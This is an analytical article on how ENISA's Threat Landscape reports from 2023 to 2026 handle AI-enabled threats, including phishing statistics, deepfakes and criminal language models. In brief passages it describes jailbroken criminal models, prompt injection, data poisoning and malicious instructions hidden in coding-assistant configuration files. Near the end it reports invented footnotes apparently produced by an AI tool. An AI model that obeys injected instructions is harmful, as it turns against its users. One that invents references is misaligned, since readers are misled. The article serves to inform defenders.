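# Juhan Lepassaar and the treatment of AI-enabled threats in ENISA's Threat Landscape reports, 2023 to 2025

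## Who is Juhan Lepassaar, and what is the ENISA Threat Landscape?

Juhan Lepassaar, an Estonian official, has headed the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) since 16 October 2019. The agency is based in Athens and has published the ENISA Threat Landscape, a yearly survey of cyber threats to the EU, since 2013. Recent editions cover attackers' use of artificial intelligence alongside older threats such as ransomware, malicious software that locks or steals a victim's data so that criminals can demand payment.

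Lepassaar came to the job from EU policy, not computer security. According to the official biography, ENISA's *The Executive Director*, he started at the Estonian Government Office, where for five years he led the country's coordination of EU affairs and advised the prime minister on them. He then spent six years at the European Commission, mostly as head of cabinet (in effect chief of staff) to Andrus Ansip, the vice-president responsible for the Digital Single Market. In that post he led the preparation and negotiation of the Cybersecurity Act, the 2019 law that made ENISA a permanent agency and set its powers. He was one of 80 candidates for the ENISA job and won the necessary two-thirds of the votes in the first round, according to The Baltic Times' *Estonia* (2019). ENISA announced at its twentieth anniversary that the management board had given him a second five-year term, which began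 in October 2024.

### What ENISA can and cannot do

ENISA informs and advises, helps national incident-response teams work together, runs joint exercises, and drafts the schemes the Commission adopts for certifying the cybersecurity of products. The 2019 Act added the certification work and gave ENISA a larger part in coordinating the response to cyber crises, according to *The EU Agency for Cybersecurity welcomes its new Executive Director*, ENISA's press release for Lepassaar's first day. In January 2026 the Commission proposed revising the Act. EuRepoC (2026), a research project that records cyber incidents, describes the aim as closer cooperation between member states, mainly through a stronger operational role for ENISA.

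National authorities and the Commission enforce the EU's AI Act. ENISA does not regulate AI, and it can neither approve an AI model nor order a company to withdraw one, so its Threat Landscape reports are not binding. They matter because of their audience: *ENISA Threat Landscape 2024* (ENISA, 2024) names strategic decision-makers and policy-makers as its main readers.

### Four terms

Social engineering means deceiving people into giving access, money or information. The trick may involve technology, but it depends on a person making a mistake. The 2024 report lists eleven forms, starting with phishing, in which a fraudulent message gets the recipient to open a file, follow a link or type in a password. Phishing by telephone is called vishing.

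Phishing is one part of social engineering, and ENISA uses the word broadly. Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues (2025), in *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025*, count vishing, malicious bulk email and malicious online advertisements as phishing. In their data, phishing in this broad sense was how attackers first got in about 60 percent of the time. Percentages of phishing emails, of all phishing and of all social engineering therefore measure different things and are not interchangeable.

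A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and can write prose and computer code on request. ChatGPT runs on one. A deepfake is audio, an image or a video made or altered with AI to imitate a real person. The categories overlap. For example, a phone call in a cloned voice of a company's finance director is a deepfake, a vishing attack and social engineering.

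### How ENISA makes a report

ENISA (2025) describes the current procedure in *ENISA Cybersecurity Threat Landscape Methodology*, which it published in August 2025 and used for that year's report. Analysts first decide whom the report is for and what questions those readers need answered, then list sources for each question. To find out which ransomware strains criminals use most against EU organisations, for example, they consult the sites where ransomware gangs publish stolen data, ENISA's knowledge base, and the agency's contacts.

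ENISA then collects information daily. Most of it comes from open sources such as news, security companies' research, social media and criminals' own announcements. Member states and the private companies in ENISA's Cyber Partnership Programme voluntarily add anonymised information.

Suppose a ransomware gang claims on its site to have broken into a hospital in France. An analyst who finds the claim grades it on a scale that intelligence services use, with a letter from A to E for the reliability of the source and a number from 1 to 5 for the credibility of the claim. F and 6 mean that the analyst cannot judge. The analyst also scores the event's importance to the EU as high, medium or low, then uses these marks to decide whether to keep the item.

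For each item they keep, analysts answer a fixed set of questions. They record whether the incident hit at least one member state, whether it crossed borders, which sectors and systems it affected, and how badly. They also record the attackers' methods and aims. The answers go into a standard format, which lets analysts connect the hospital case with others and add political context. None of the questions is specifically about AI, though an analyst could note its use under the attackers' methods.

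Interpretation comes next, and ENISA acknowledges that people do most of it. The analysts counter bias with structured techniques, such as looking for alternative explanations and for data that do not fit, and also rely on what ENISA calls "unaided expert judgement". The draft then goes through internal review, an expert group, management approval and proofreading. For the 2025 edition, the reviewers included the networks of national liaison officers and national incident-response teams, as well as the partner companies. These reviewers know the field, but the procedure has no separate step for confirming that each footnote leads to a source that supports the sentence. ENISA had to edit the 2025 report's references twice after publication, in December 2025 and January 2026.

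The ENISA Threat Landscape reports use words of estimative probability, a fixed vocabulary of terms such as "likely" and "highly likely", to separate ENISA's own judgements from what others have reported. When Boutemeur and colleagues write that criminals targeted outside service providers "highly likely" to make their attacks more efficient, they are giving ENISA's assessment of the motive. When they write that the number of passwords and keys exposed in code repositories "reportedly" rose by 25 percent, they are repeating someone else's finding. They refer readers to a matrix of these terms in the appendix, but the contents page lists only techniques, vulnerabilities and a lexicon there. The 2025 sentence that puts AI-supported phishing at more than 80 percent of social engineering also contains the word "reportedly", so that figure is not ENISA's own count.

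### What the data miss

Open sources overrepresent attacks that somebody wants the public to notice. The clearest example is distributed denial of service, or DDoS, in which attackers flood a website with traffic to make it stop responding. Hacktivists, who attack for political reasons, carry out most of the DDoS attacks in ENISA's data and usually announce them. DDoS made up 76.7 percent of the incidents in the 2025 report, but only 2 percent of hacktivist incidents disrupted a service, according to ENISA's press release for that edition, *EU consistently targeted by diverse yet convergent threat groups*.

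Boutemeur and colleagues note that cyberespionage is typically reported between six months and more than four years after the event. Their cut-off was 30 June 2025, the last day of the period they covered, so a campaign from the spring of 2025 would have come to light too late even with a delay of only six months. Espionage accounts for 7.2 percent of the activity in the dataset, but the true share is probably higher by an unknown amount.

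The Threat Landscape acknowledges several other weaknesses. Many public accounts are vague, describing a victim only as a private company or giving a location only as "Europe", and 28.5 percent of the incidents have no sector attached. An organisation active in several sectors is listed under one of them or under "unknown". More reports of a given threat may reflect readers' interest more than attackers' activity. The data on foreign information manipulation (deceptive campaigns from abroad to influence public opinion) come from the EU's diplomatic service and cover only activity with suspected links to Russia, and the report warns against drawing general trends from them.

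The percentages also need careful reading. More than three quarters of the 4,875 incidents were DDoS attacks, which don't require access to the target's systems. The 60 percent figure for phishing as the entry point must therefore refer to the much smaller group of cases in which ENISA could identify one. In about 73 percent of the phishing cases, the analysts did not know what happened next.

AI use is harder to detect than any of this. A gang may boast of stealing a database, but the victim of a fraudulent email often cannot tell whether a language model wrote it. Analysts who rely on published accounts will mostly learn of AI use when a security company or an AI developer reports it.

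### Why the incident counts do not form a trend

| Edition | Period covered | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | July 2022 to June 2023 | about 2,580, plus 220 aimed at two or more member states |
| 2024 | July 2023 to June 2024 | 11,079, including 322 aimed at two or more member states |
| 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 | 4,875 |
| 2026 | January to December 2025 | 8,257 |

The 2023 figures come from *EU Elections at Risk with Rise of AI-Enabled Information Manipulation*, ENISA's press release for that edition, and the 2026 total comes from *Europe’s technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (Pogorelec, 2026). Attacks on Europe are very unlikely to have followed the pattern in the column, where they roughly quadruple, then fall by more than half, then rise by about 70 percent.

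Part of the explanation is that the 11,079 total seems to include incidents outside the EU, although ENISA printed it in a passage about threats to the EU. In a slide presentation on the 2024 edition, ENISA split the incidents into 4,730 "global" and 5,305 "EU" ones. These add up to 10,035, about a thousand fewer than the published total, so the split is only a rough guide. The 2025 count is 56 percent lower than the published total but only 8 percent lower than the EU figure.

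The procedure also changed. The 2024 edition followed a methodology from 2022, and the 2025 edition followed the new one. ENISA had also moved the work into its daily threat-analysis service in January 2025, halfway through the period the 2025 report covers. ENISA stresses that it curated the dataset to avoid inflating the threat. According to its *Exploring the evolution of the cyber threat landscape*, the next edition switched to the calendar year, so the 2025 and 2026 reports both cover January to June 2025.

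The last jump in the table looks odd because the two datasets overlap by half a year. By the published percentages, DDoS attacks rose modestly, from about 3,740 in the 2025 report to about 4,240 in the 2026 one, while all other incidents rose from about 1,140 to about 4,020. Some of this may be real, but a change in what ENISA collects, or in how it sorts the data, would explain an increase that large more easily than a sudden tripling of intrusions. Hinton (2026), in *ENISA Threat Landscape 2026 Separates Volume From Impact*, an article for the insurance trade, likewise argues that three of the year-on-year trends do not hold.

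ENISA cautions in its 2024 report that a rise in reported attacks does not necessarily mean that attacks have increased, because press attention can push the number up, as can criminals who claim victims they have barely affected. The counts are best read as the size of each year's sample.

### Whose words are they?

ENISA's staff write the Threat Landscape. Eight of them signed the 2025 report, together with the strategic communications division of the EU's diplomatic service. Lepassaar is not among the authors or the contributors and colleagues they thank. The 2026 edition names no individuals and lists ENISA as the sole author. ENISA (2026) discloses that it made limited use of AI to collect and process data, and that experts reviewed the output.

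As executive director, Lepassaar manages ENISA and is responsible for what it publishes. He also presents its findings. In November 2023 he told a professional forum in Budapest about the 2,580 incidents, according to Hungarian Conservative's *Ransomware Dominates as Cybersecurity Incidents Soar* (2023). But the legal notice in each report attributes the views in it to ENISA, so it would be a mistake to quote the reports as his own words.

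The press releases separate Lepassaar's remarks from the agency's findings on AI. In the release for the 2025 edition, his quotation is about how a disruption to one service can spread along a supply chain, while the figure of more than 80 percent for AI-supported phishing appears in the agency's own text. In the autumn of 2026, however, he gave the Estonian broadcaster ERR his own account of how AI agents work and why they go wrong, according to Daily Baltic's *EU cybersecurity chief says AI exploits freedom humans give it* (2026).

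## What do the 2023, 2024 and 2025 reports say about attackers' use of AI?

ENISA warned in 2023 that attackers might misuse AI. In 2024 it judged AI's effect on social engineering "still limited", and in 2025 it called AI "a defining element of the threat landscape". Its account of what attackers do with AI changed much less than its wording did. Attackers mostly use AI to write, translate, impersonate and look things up, all of which they did before they had AI.

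### What AI changes for the attacker

LLMs make it easier for phishers to send convincing messages in bulk. Phishers could already send a clumsy message to a million people for almost nothing, but a good one, in the recipient's language and with details of their job, took time to research and write. A criminal who speaks no Finnish can now send fluent Finnish, so bad grammar is no longer much of a warning sign. Criminals can also put personal details that people have posted online into thousands of different messages at little extra cost. Voice cloning similarly lets telephone fraudsters impersonate people without a talent for imitation.

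Phishing attackers also need things that AI does not supply, including a copy of a login page, servers that email filters don't block, and a way to turn stolen passwords into money. Criminals can rent much of this. Boutemeur and colleagues describe phishing-as-a-service platforms, which build imitation login pages from templates. One of them, Darcula, impersonated more than 200 organisations, and its customers targeted victims in over a hundred countries. The 2025 executive summary cites these platforms, not AI, as its evidence that phishing has become an industry. A rise in the volume or polish of phishing is therefore weak evidence of AI use.

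### Phishing messages

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, about halfway through the period that the 2023 edition covers. When ENISA announced that edition, it warned about the "potential misuse" of chatbots in phishing, information manipulation and cybercrime, but gave no cases or figures. It added that several older techniques took much less effort, still worked very well and were making a comeback, such as malicious advertisements and search engine poisoning, in which attackers push harmful pages up the search results. State-linked groups, too, were relying mainly on traditional targeted emails and social networks.

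By 2024 ENISA was reporting actual use of AI by attackers. Criminals had "enlisted ChatGPT and similar tools to co-author their fraudulent communications", and researchers had found FraudGPT, a tool made for writing scam emails. Attackers were also feeding published information about their victims into generative AI to produce tailored bait. In the same edition, ENISA judged the impact "still limited", based on the number of incidents. The passage containing that judgement covers generative AI in social engineering generally but is mostly about deepfakes.

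The phishing counts in the 2024 edition don't show a surge in AI-written email either. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, observed almost five million phishing attacks in 2023, a record, but just under a million in the first quarter of 2024, compared with 1.6 million a year earlier. ENISA acknowledged that its sources did not all agree and concluded that phishing had been declining. Elsewhere in the edition, it quoted a forecast by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over two years. The decline does not refute that forecast, since the two years had barely begun, and criminals with better messages may need to send fewer of them.

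The 2025 edition gives a much higher figure, in two versions. In the section on AI, Boutemeur and colleagues write that reportedly over 80 percent of the phishing emails identified between September 2024 and February 2025 used AI "to some extent", a figure from the security-training company KnowBe4. According to the executive summary, AI-supported phishing reportedly makes up more than 80 percent of all observed social engineering worldwide. The second claim is far broader and omits "to some extent", a qualifier that could cover an email that AI had only translated.

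Even if the narrower claim is right, it does not contradict the 2024 judgement, because the claim is about how many emails involve AI and the judgement is about how much difference AI makes. Most phishers could be using an LLM as office workers use a spell-checker, with little effect on how many people they fool. None of the three editions compares the success rates of AI-written and ordinary phishing, which is the information a defender would most want.

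### Deepfakes and cloned voices in fraud

In 2023 ENISA wrote that deepfakes could make social engineering more realistic and better targeted. A year later, it explained that real-time deepfake tools had not been good enough in 2023 for such a social engineering campaign.

A finance worker at the British engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call with what appeared to be the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues, all of whom were deepfakes. ENISA called it the first incident with convincing generated video, and noted that deepfake scams were still less frequent than other criminal uses of AI. It also reported that criminals had taken facial recognition data from victims' phones and used face-swapping services to turn it into deepfakes.

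Telephone fraud had changed less by 2024, when ENISA noted that people were still making scam calls themselves. It expected synthetic voices to let criminals automate the calls and operate on a much larger scale. A year later, Boutemeur and colleagues treated the use of AI in vishing and impersonation fraud as established. They gave no count of such calls, and one of the cases they cited, the Arup fraud, took place before their reporting period.

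They also link deepfakes to "pig-butchering" scams, in which a fraudster spends weeks or months building a relationship with the victim and then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. These scams grew by almost 40 percent in 2024 and reportedly brought in between €9.1 billion and €11.4 billion. Published accounts describe increased use of generative AI and of deepfake videos that imitate people the victim trusts. It is unknown how much of the growth is due to AI, and the scam was already spreading worldwide in 2019.

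### Deepfakes and cloned voices in information manipulation

ENISA published the 2023 edition on 19 October 2023, less than eight months before the European Parliament elections of June 2024. It led its announcement with AI-enabled information manipulation mostly because the elections were near. ENISA's researchers also argued that information manipulation should count as a cybersecurity threat, and that growing malicious use of AI made vigilance before the elections more important, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ENISA Warns of Rising AI Manipulation Ahead of Upcoming European Elections*. The choice had little to do with how common such manipulation was. Ransomware accounted for 34 percent of the threats in that edition and DDoS for 28 percent, and the announcement contains no example of manipulation made with AI.

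The next edition covered the period to the end of June 2024, which included the elections. ENISA listed AI-enabled manipulation among its key trends, but described its scale as limited, though evolving. Some groups seemed to be testing what AI could do for them. The examples, mostly from elsewhere, included a fake recording in which a candidate appeared to talk about rigging an election, a Chinese campaign whose probably AI-generated images drew significant engagement on social media, and a spam tool that hacktivists had built with generative AI to promote pro-Azerbaijan messages. ENISA thought the main danger was that AI would help spread false posts, articles and pictures on a massive scale, and did not expect entirely new kinds of threat.

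For 2025, the EU's diplomatic service documented 86 manipulation operations against EU bodies and member states' public institutions. AI featured in 14.3 percent of recorded cases, or about a dozen if the percentage refers to the same 86. The most active campaign, which researchers call Matryoshka, accounted for 18 of the 86. It produces videos that appear to come from EU institutions, police forces or news organisations, some with cloned voices. One group of fake accounts posts the videos and a larger group spreads them. In June 2025, Matryoshka cloned an EU official's voice for the first time.

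The 14.3 percent figure is probably an undercount, since text from an LLM is harder to recognise than a cloned voice. But much of the other material needed no AI. Fake news articles were the most common type of content, and campaigns also took real quotations and pictures out of context.

That count excludes two other cases in the 2025 edition. A pro-China network called Green Cicada ran 5,000 AI-operated accounts on X, some of which claimed to be in the EU. In Romania, the Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the November 2024 presidential election after intelligence agencies presented evidence of Russian-linked interference. Boutemeur and colleagues say the interference included "AI-driven misinformation", but they don't say how much of the interference depended on AI.

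### Malware, reconnaissance and false identities

ENISA had modest evidence of AI-written malware in 2024. It knew of incidents in which attackers had used scripts for PowerShell, the command tool built into Windows, that an LLM had "likely" generated. In the 2024 report's chapter on threats to data, ENISA goes much further, writing that hackers are using generative AI to create new ransomware, evade defences and train themselves. This is hard to reconcile with the same report's chapter on attackers, which describes AI as enhancing existing techniques.

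Boutemeur and colleagues are closer to the cautious version. They mention malware development in a single clause, and one of the four sources they cite for it is about the PowerShell scripts from the previous edition. They say that until 2025 attackers had tried to use consumer AI tools to improve existing operations but had not achieved "breakthrough capabilities".

State-linked groups' use of AI also looks similar in the 2024 and 2025 editions. The 2024 edition reports that Russian, North Korean, Iranian and Chinese groups used LLMs such as ChatGPT for scripting, phishing, research into software vulnerabilities and reconnaissance, which means learning about a target before attacking it. The 2025 edition reports that groups linked to China, Iran and North Korea used Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT primarily as research assistants, but also for reconnaissance and to get past software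 that flags unusual behaviour. It does not explain why Russia is missing from this list. Much of this information comes from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, which can see what users ask their models, so it mostly covers attackers who use commercial services and get caught.

The clearest new use of AI in the 2025 report is to support false identities. North Korean operatives apply for remote IT jobs under invented names, then send home the salary, steal information, or both. The 2024 edition already described North Korean groups that set up fake companies and attackers who were hired under false pretences, but it did not connect this with AI. In 2025, Boutemeur and colleagues report that the group Famous Chollima used AI to create convincing LinkedIn profiles and help its operatives communicate with employers. It was the most active North Korean group in the EU and looked for work at defence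 and government-related organisations, among others. Some of its operatives extorted their employers when their contracts ended.

AI plausibly matters more here than in a single phishing email, because an impostor has to write like a competent colleague for months. The harm still comes from the access any remote employee would have, and identity checks during hiring address that risk whether or not the applicant used an LLM.

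### Criminal language models

Mainstream LLMs refuse many harmful requests, and criminals have looked for ways to bypass these refusals, or "jailbreak" the models. FraudGPT was the only criminal product that ENISA named among its key trends in 2024. Boutemeur and colleagues add WormGPT and EscapeGPT and describe all three as "jailbroken or retrained" models, which criminals use to automate social engineering and develop malicious tools faster. A jailbroken model still belongs to somebody else, and if it runs on a commercial service, the provider may notice the misuse and close the account.

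In ENISA's 2025 report, Boutemeur and colleagues single out Xanthorox AI, which appeared early that year. Its sellers present it as a stand-alone system that doesn't rely on a mainstream model. ENISA says it "likely indicates" that some groups are moving from jailbreaking mainstream models to running customised tools on their own servers, where they are harder to detect. If so, AI companies would no longer see what those users do, and ENISA would lose one of its main sources on AI misuse.

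However, the edition describes stand-alone malicious systems inconsistently. The section first presents their emergence as a fact "of particular concern", but where it names Xanthorox, it calls such systems only "allegedly" stand-alone. The second wording is safer because criminals have good reason to exaggerate what they are selling. The edition also gives no evidence that Xanthorox can do anything a jailbroken model cannot.

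### AI as bait and as target

Some attacks in the reports involve AI tools but rely on older techniques that don't require the attacker to use AI, so it would be a mistake to count them as AI-powered. In 2024 ENISA described criminals who stole ChatGPT users' passwords and advertised fake AI services on Facebook. The 2025 edition lists malware-delivering websites that imitated the video generators Kling AI and Luma AI, the image tool Canva Dream Lab and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Other criminals disguised ransomware as installers for AI tools.

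AI systems are also targets. In 2024 ENISA concentrated on data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, and prompt injection, in which someone writes input that makes a chatbot ignore its instructions. It cited a public challenge by the training company Immersive Labs in which 88 percent of participants tricked a chatbot into revealing sensitive information. ENISA also wrote that data poisoning was becoming the most critical threat to AI and machine learning.

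The 2025 report focuses on the AI supply chain, meaning the models, code packages and tools that developers use to build software. Attackers hid malware in machine-learning models and in packages for the Python programming language. Researchers showed that attackers could also hide malicious instructions in configuration files read by coding assistants such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot. They also coined the term "slopsquatting" for the risk that an attacker could publish harmful software under the name of a nonexistent package that an assistant had recommended.

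ENISA announced that attacks on the AI supply chain were rising, but the supporting section of the report gives only examples, several of which are demonstrations by researchers. In that section, Boutemeur and colleagues acknowledge that, according to public evidence, criminals misuse AI tools more often than they try to compromise AI systems. The executive summary omits this and lists model poisoning alongside jailbroken models and synthetic media, as if attackers routinely used all three.

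### "Predictable" and "defining"

Most of this material is in the last of the 2025 edition's five sections on general trends, titled "Predictable use of AI". The executive summary calls AI "a defining element". A development can be both expected and important, but "predictable" suits the evidence better. "Defining" implies that the threats to the EU would look substantially different without AI, and the 2025 edition doesn't show this. Most of its incidents were DDoS attacks by hacktivists with cheap tools, and its account of ransomware is about leaked code, police operations and rivalries between gangs.

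### What the 2026 edition keeps, drops and adds

ENISA published the next edition on 22 September 2026. It covers calendar year 2025, including "early 2025", the date the previous edition gave for its 80 percent claim. In the executive summary's findings for the year, ENISA does not repeat that figure, give any other percentage for AI, or use the phrase "defining element". The only sentence on AI there describes its "continued integration" into the activities of criminals, state-linked groups and manipulation campaigns.

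In the summary, phishing campaigns account for 77.8 percent, apparently of social engineering. This figure could be mistaken for the earlier one, but it covers all phishing, with or without AI. According to ENISA, phishing kits and criminal services increasingly support these campaigns. ENISA also singles out text-message phishing and ClickFix, neither of which requires AI. ClickFix uses a fake verification page to persuade people to run a harmful command on their own computer.

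AI no longer has its own heading in the table of contents. Fraud and impersonation now have one, ahead of data breaches and ransomware. The 2025 edition had given online scams what it called "at least a cursory mention".

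## How good is the evidence behind the AI claims?

ENISA's figure of more than 80 percent comes from one security company, KnowBe4, which sells the email filter that produced the data. KnowBe4 does not explain in its report how it recognised AI in an email, and ENISA cannot confirm the figure from its own incident data.

### What KnowBe4 counted

KnowBe4 sells email security software and training that teaches employees to recognise phishing. According to its *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2025), 82.6 percent of phishing emails between 15 September 2024 and 14 February 2025 "utilized AI". In its press release, KnowBe4 (2025) made the more careful claim that 82.6 percent of the phishing emails it had analysed showed "some use of AI".

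The emails come from Defend, a filter that customers add to the ones built into Microsoft 365 and other email systems. The sample therefore covers organisations that bought Defend, and it probably overrepresents emails that had already got past another filter. KnowBe4 advertises more than 70,000 customers worldwide, but the report doesn't state how many use Defend, how many emails were analysed or which countries they came from.

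The report also does not define "use of AI", which could include text the victim never reads. KnowBe4 describes one such email, in which AI-generated filler padded a ransomware attachment to slow down security scanners and change the file's digital fingerprint. If such emails count, the percentage is a poor measure of how persuasive phishing has become.

Much of KnowBe4's count of phishing emails that used AI may depend on whether the emails were polymorphic. Phishers send polymorphic emails in a series, changing a small detail each time, such as the sender's name, so that a filter that blocks one does not recognise the next. KnowBe4 found polymorphic features in 76.4 percent of phishing attacks in 2024. It found AI use in 73.8 percent of all phishing emails that year and in 90.9 percent of the polymorphic ones. These figures imply that about 94 percent of the emails KnowBe4 attributed to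 AI were polymorphic, and that it found AI use in only about 18 percent of the non-polymorphic emails.

Criminals who vary their emails may well use AI to do it. But KnowBe4 may be treating variation as a sign of AI, which would be a serious problem because ordinary software can vary emails too. One of its examples of a polymorphic subject line is "Delta Airlines" followed by random characters, and a few lines of code could generate thousands of those without a language model.

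A simple formula shows why this matters more than ordinary detection errors. Let *p* be the true share of phishing emails that involve AI, *t* the share of those that the method correctly flags, and *f* the share of the remaining emails that it flags by mistake:

flagged share = *p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

If the method catches 95 percent of AI emails and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others, KnowBe4's flagged share of 82.6 percent would mean a true share of about 86 percent. For the true share to be only 50 percent, the method would have to wrongly flag about 70 percent of the emails made without AI. That error rate would be terrible for a tool that judges writing style, but it is quite possible for one that misclassifies scripted variation as AI.

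KnowBe4 is also careless with some of the report's other numbers. It gives 57.9 percent as the share of phishing emails sent from compromised accounts in one place, and as the increase in such emails in another. Its monthly chart of polymorphic emails peaks at 74.3 percent in December 2024, so the figure for the whole year can hardly have reached 76.4 percent. The monthly figures average about 57 percent, close to what KnowBe4 reports for mass-mailed phishing alone, so the chart may cover only that. If 57 percent were right for all phishing, the overlap between AI use and polymorphism would be closer to 70 percent than 94.

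KnowBe4 has a commercial interest in the result. In its report, it predicts that AI will make the traditional approach of grouping phishing emails into campaigns impossible by 2027, and recommends products that can detect polymorphic campaigns. *Key Takeaways from the KnowBe4 2025 Phishing Threat Trends Report* (Dyer, 2025) summarises the findings and then invites readers to request a demonstration of Defend. This doesn't make the number false. Companies that filter email see far more phishing than a public agency does, so ENISA has to rely on their data. But ENISA says on its *Cyber Threats* page that the Threat Landscape aims to be "industry and vendor agnostic", and it should have treated a vendor's unexplained percentage with more caution than the word "reportedly" conveys.

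### Other measurements

KnowBe4's later publications do not fill the gap. *What AI Can't Hide When It Writes a Phishing Email* describes an email that opened with the sort of introductory text an LLM produces before the message itself. That is strong evidence that AI was used in one email, but a criminal can delete the introduction, so counting such slips cannot establish how common AI use is.

KnowBe4's figure had risen to 86 percent by April 2026. TechIntelPro's *KnowBe4 Research Finds 86% of Phishing Attacks Are AI-Driven* (2026) reproduces the announcement, which calls the attacks "AI driven". The Register's *Most phishing now uses AI, says KnowBe4* (2026) describes the same result as nearly 86 percent of campaigns with "some sort of use of AI", and adds a caution about the report's accuracy. A campaign can consist of one email or a million, so this percentage may not be comparable with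 the 82.6 percent from a year earlier, which was a share of emails.

Another vendor, Darktrace, publishes much lower numbers, but they measure something else. Its *How AI is Changing the Phishing Landscape* treats two features of phishing as signs of AI: new social engineering techniques, which rose in a year from 32 to 38 percent, and long messages, which rose from 27 to 33 percent. People can produce both without AI, and an LLM can also write short messages, so these percentages can't confirm or refute KnowBe4's result.

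To measure convincingly how much phishing is written with AI, researchers would first try their detection method on emails of known authorship and report how often it is wrong. They would then apply it to a sample whose size and origin they disclose. Even a perfect count would not show whether AI makes phishing more effective. To find that out, researchers could randomly assign employees to receive AI-written or human-written test emails and compare how many in each group click.

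### From phishing emails to all social engineering

In their section on AI, Boutemeur and colleagues cite KnowBe4's report in a footnote and stay close to its wording, though they change "phishing emails analyzed" to "all phishing emails identified". The executive summary makes a broader claim, about all social engineering, without a footnote. A reader who reads only the summary cannot tell that the figure comes from a single company or that it was about email.

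The broader claim does not follow from the narrower one. If 82.6 percent of phishing emails involve AI, AI-supported phishing emails can exceed 80 percent of social engineering only if phishing emails make up at least 97 percent of it. That would leave at most 3 percent for scam calls, text messages, fake websites and fraudulent job applications, which the same edition describes at length. ENISA's next edition gives a figure of 77.8 percent for phishing of all kinds. If that is phishing's share of social engineering, and if it also held worldwide in early 2025, AI-supported phishing could not have exceeded 80 percent even if all phishing had used AI.

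ENISA nevertheless used the broader version in its press release. Some coverage then dropped the remaining hedge, "reportedly". Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Dominates EU-Wide Intrusions, says ENISA*, for example, presented the figure as ENISA's own claim, directly after percentages that did come from ENISA's data.

KnowBe4's *Phishing Remains the Top Initial Access Vector in Cyberattacks Across Europe*, a blog post from 17 October 2025, also quotes ENISA's sentence about social engineering worldwide, without mentioning that the number is KnowBe4's own. An advertisement for another of the company's products follows the quotation. The author may not have recognised the figure, since ENISA had changed what the figure described. Either way, readers could easily think a public agency had confirmed what KnowBe4 had been reporting, when there was only one measurement.

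### What the incident data show

ENISA's own data cannot be used to check the AI claims. Boutemeur and colleagues' overview of the 4,875 incidents breaks them down by type, entry point, malicious software, outcome and motive, but not by whether the attackers used AI. The 14.3 percent figure for AI in information manipulation covers a different set of cases.

The 80 percent figure does not describe the attacks ENISA recorded. Only about 870 of the incidents, or 17.8 percent, were intrusions, and most of the others were DDoS attacks. Even if AI had helped the attackers in every intrusion, those cases would be fewer than one in five incidents. But an intrusion usually does much more harm than a DDoS attack, so AI could still matter a great deal.

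Phishing led to only slightly more known intrusions than software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker in without deceiving anyone. Phishing was the entry point in about 60 percent of cases and vulnerabilities in 21.3 percent, but only 27 percent of the phishing cases led to a known intrusion, compared with nearly 70 percent of the vulnerability cases. Out of every 100 cases, about 16 were known intrusions through phishing and 15 were known intrusions through vulnerabilities. The real number for phishing may be higher, because ENISA does not know how most phishing cases ended. In the following edition, ENISA apparently attributes 60.4 percent of unauthorised access to vulnerabilities.

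CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's own institutions, responded to nine significant incidents in 2025. Attackers had exploited vulnerabilities in seven of them, including two that involved zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists. Nine incidents are too few for a reliable percentage, and EU institutions attract more spies than an ordinary company does. Attackers may also have used AI to find or exploit the flaws. Still, better-written emails cannot explain most of these incidents.

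In its *Threat Landscape Report 2025*, CERT-EU says that voice phishing and AI-generated deepfakes gained ground that year, and forecasts that AI-enabled social engineering will become "significantly more scalable". But its top recommendation is to install security updates promptly on internet-facing systems, which it calls the most effective single defence based on its 2025 data.

### The cases behind the deepfake and malware claims

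Boutemeur and colleagues support their statements about deepfakes and AI-written malware with lists of footnotes rather than counts. Only some of the sources concern real attacks during the reporting period.

The best-known deepfake case is the Arup fraud, for which ENISA cites a CNN story from 4 February 2024. The case is good evidence that such a fraud can succeed, but it cannot show that deepfake fraud increased in the EU between July 2024 and June 2025, because it happened earlier and the deceived employee worked in Hong Kong. According to KnowBe4, the criminals used pre-recorded videos and emailed both the meeting invitation and the payment instructions, so the case doesn't show that they could hold a live conversation using a deepfake.

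The same list includes an explainer on how voice cloning works, which supports the claim that voice cloning is possible. It also includes an article about AkiraBot, a tool that spams websites and has little to do with deepfakes or telephone fraud.

One of the four sources on malware is about BlackMamba, which security researchers built to demonstrate that malware could use an LLM to keep rewriting its own code. No criminal had attacked anyone with it. SentinelOne, the security company that published the article, asked in the headline whether BlackMamba was scareware or a wake-up call. Another covers the PowerShell scripts from the 2024 edition, which came from a real campaign against German organisations.

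FunkSec is a stronger example. The group appeared in late 2024, within the reporting period, and combined political messages with ransomware. ENISA cites an analysis by the security company Check Point, which called FunkSec an "alleged top ransomware group powered by AI" in the headline. One active group is enough to show that criminals, not only researchers, have used AI for malware, but not how many have or whether it made their attacks more damaging.

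KnowBe4 supplied some of the better evidence on false identities, because it was describing an attack on itself that it could investigate directly. In 2024 it hired a software engineer called "Kyle", who turned out to be part of North Korea's fake-employee scheme and had applied with a stolen social security number and a photograph altered with AI. He tried to install malware as soon as he switched on his new laptop, and KnowBe4 isolated his account before he could reach any data. But the case comes from the United States, and the stolen identity probably mattered at least as much as the photograph.

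### The wrong footnotes

Some of the 2025 edition's references were also wrong. Christian Dietrich and Raphael Springer, of the Institute for Internet Security at Westfälische Hochschule in Germany, became suspicious of two ENISA reports, published in October and November 2025, and clicked on the links. In the October report, apparently the Threat Landscape, 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong, or about 5 percent, according to heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, which summarises a Der Spiegel investigation.

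Web pages move and links break, so a dead link alone is weak evidence of AI use. But the researchers noticed that some of the addresses looked invented. One supposedly led to a Microsoft page about a Russian hacking group and contained "APT29", a common name for the group, but Microsoft calls it Midnight Blizzard. A language model could easily make that mistake because it produces plausible text without checking that a page exists. osna.fm's *EU Cybersecurity Agency's AI Tools Introduce Errors into Reports* adds that ENISA had not disclosed any use of AI in the reports.

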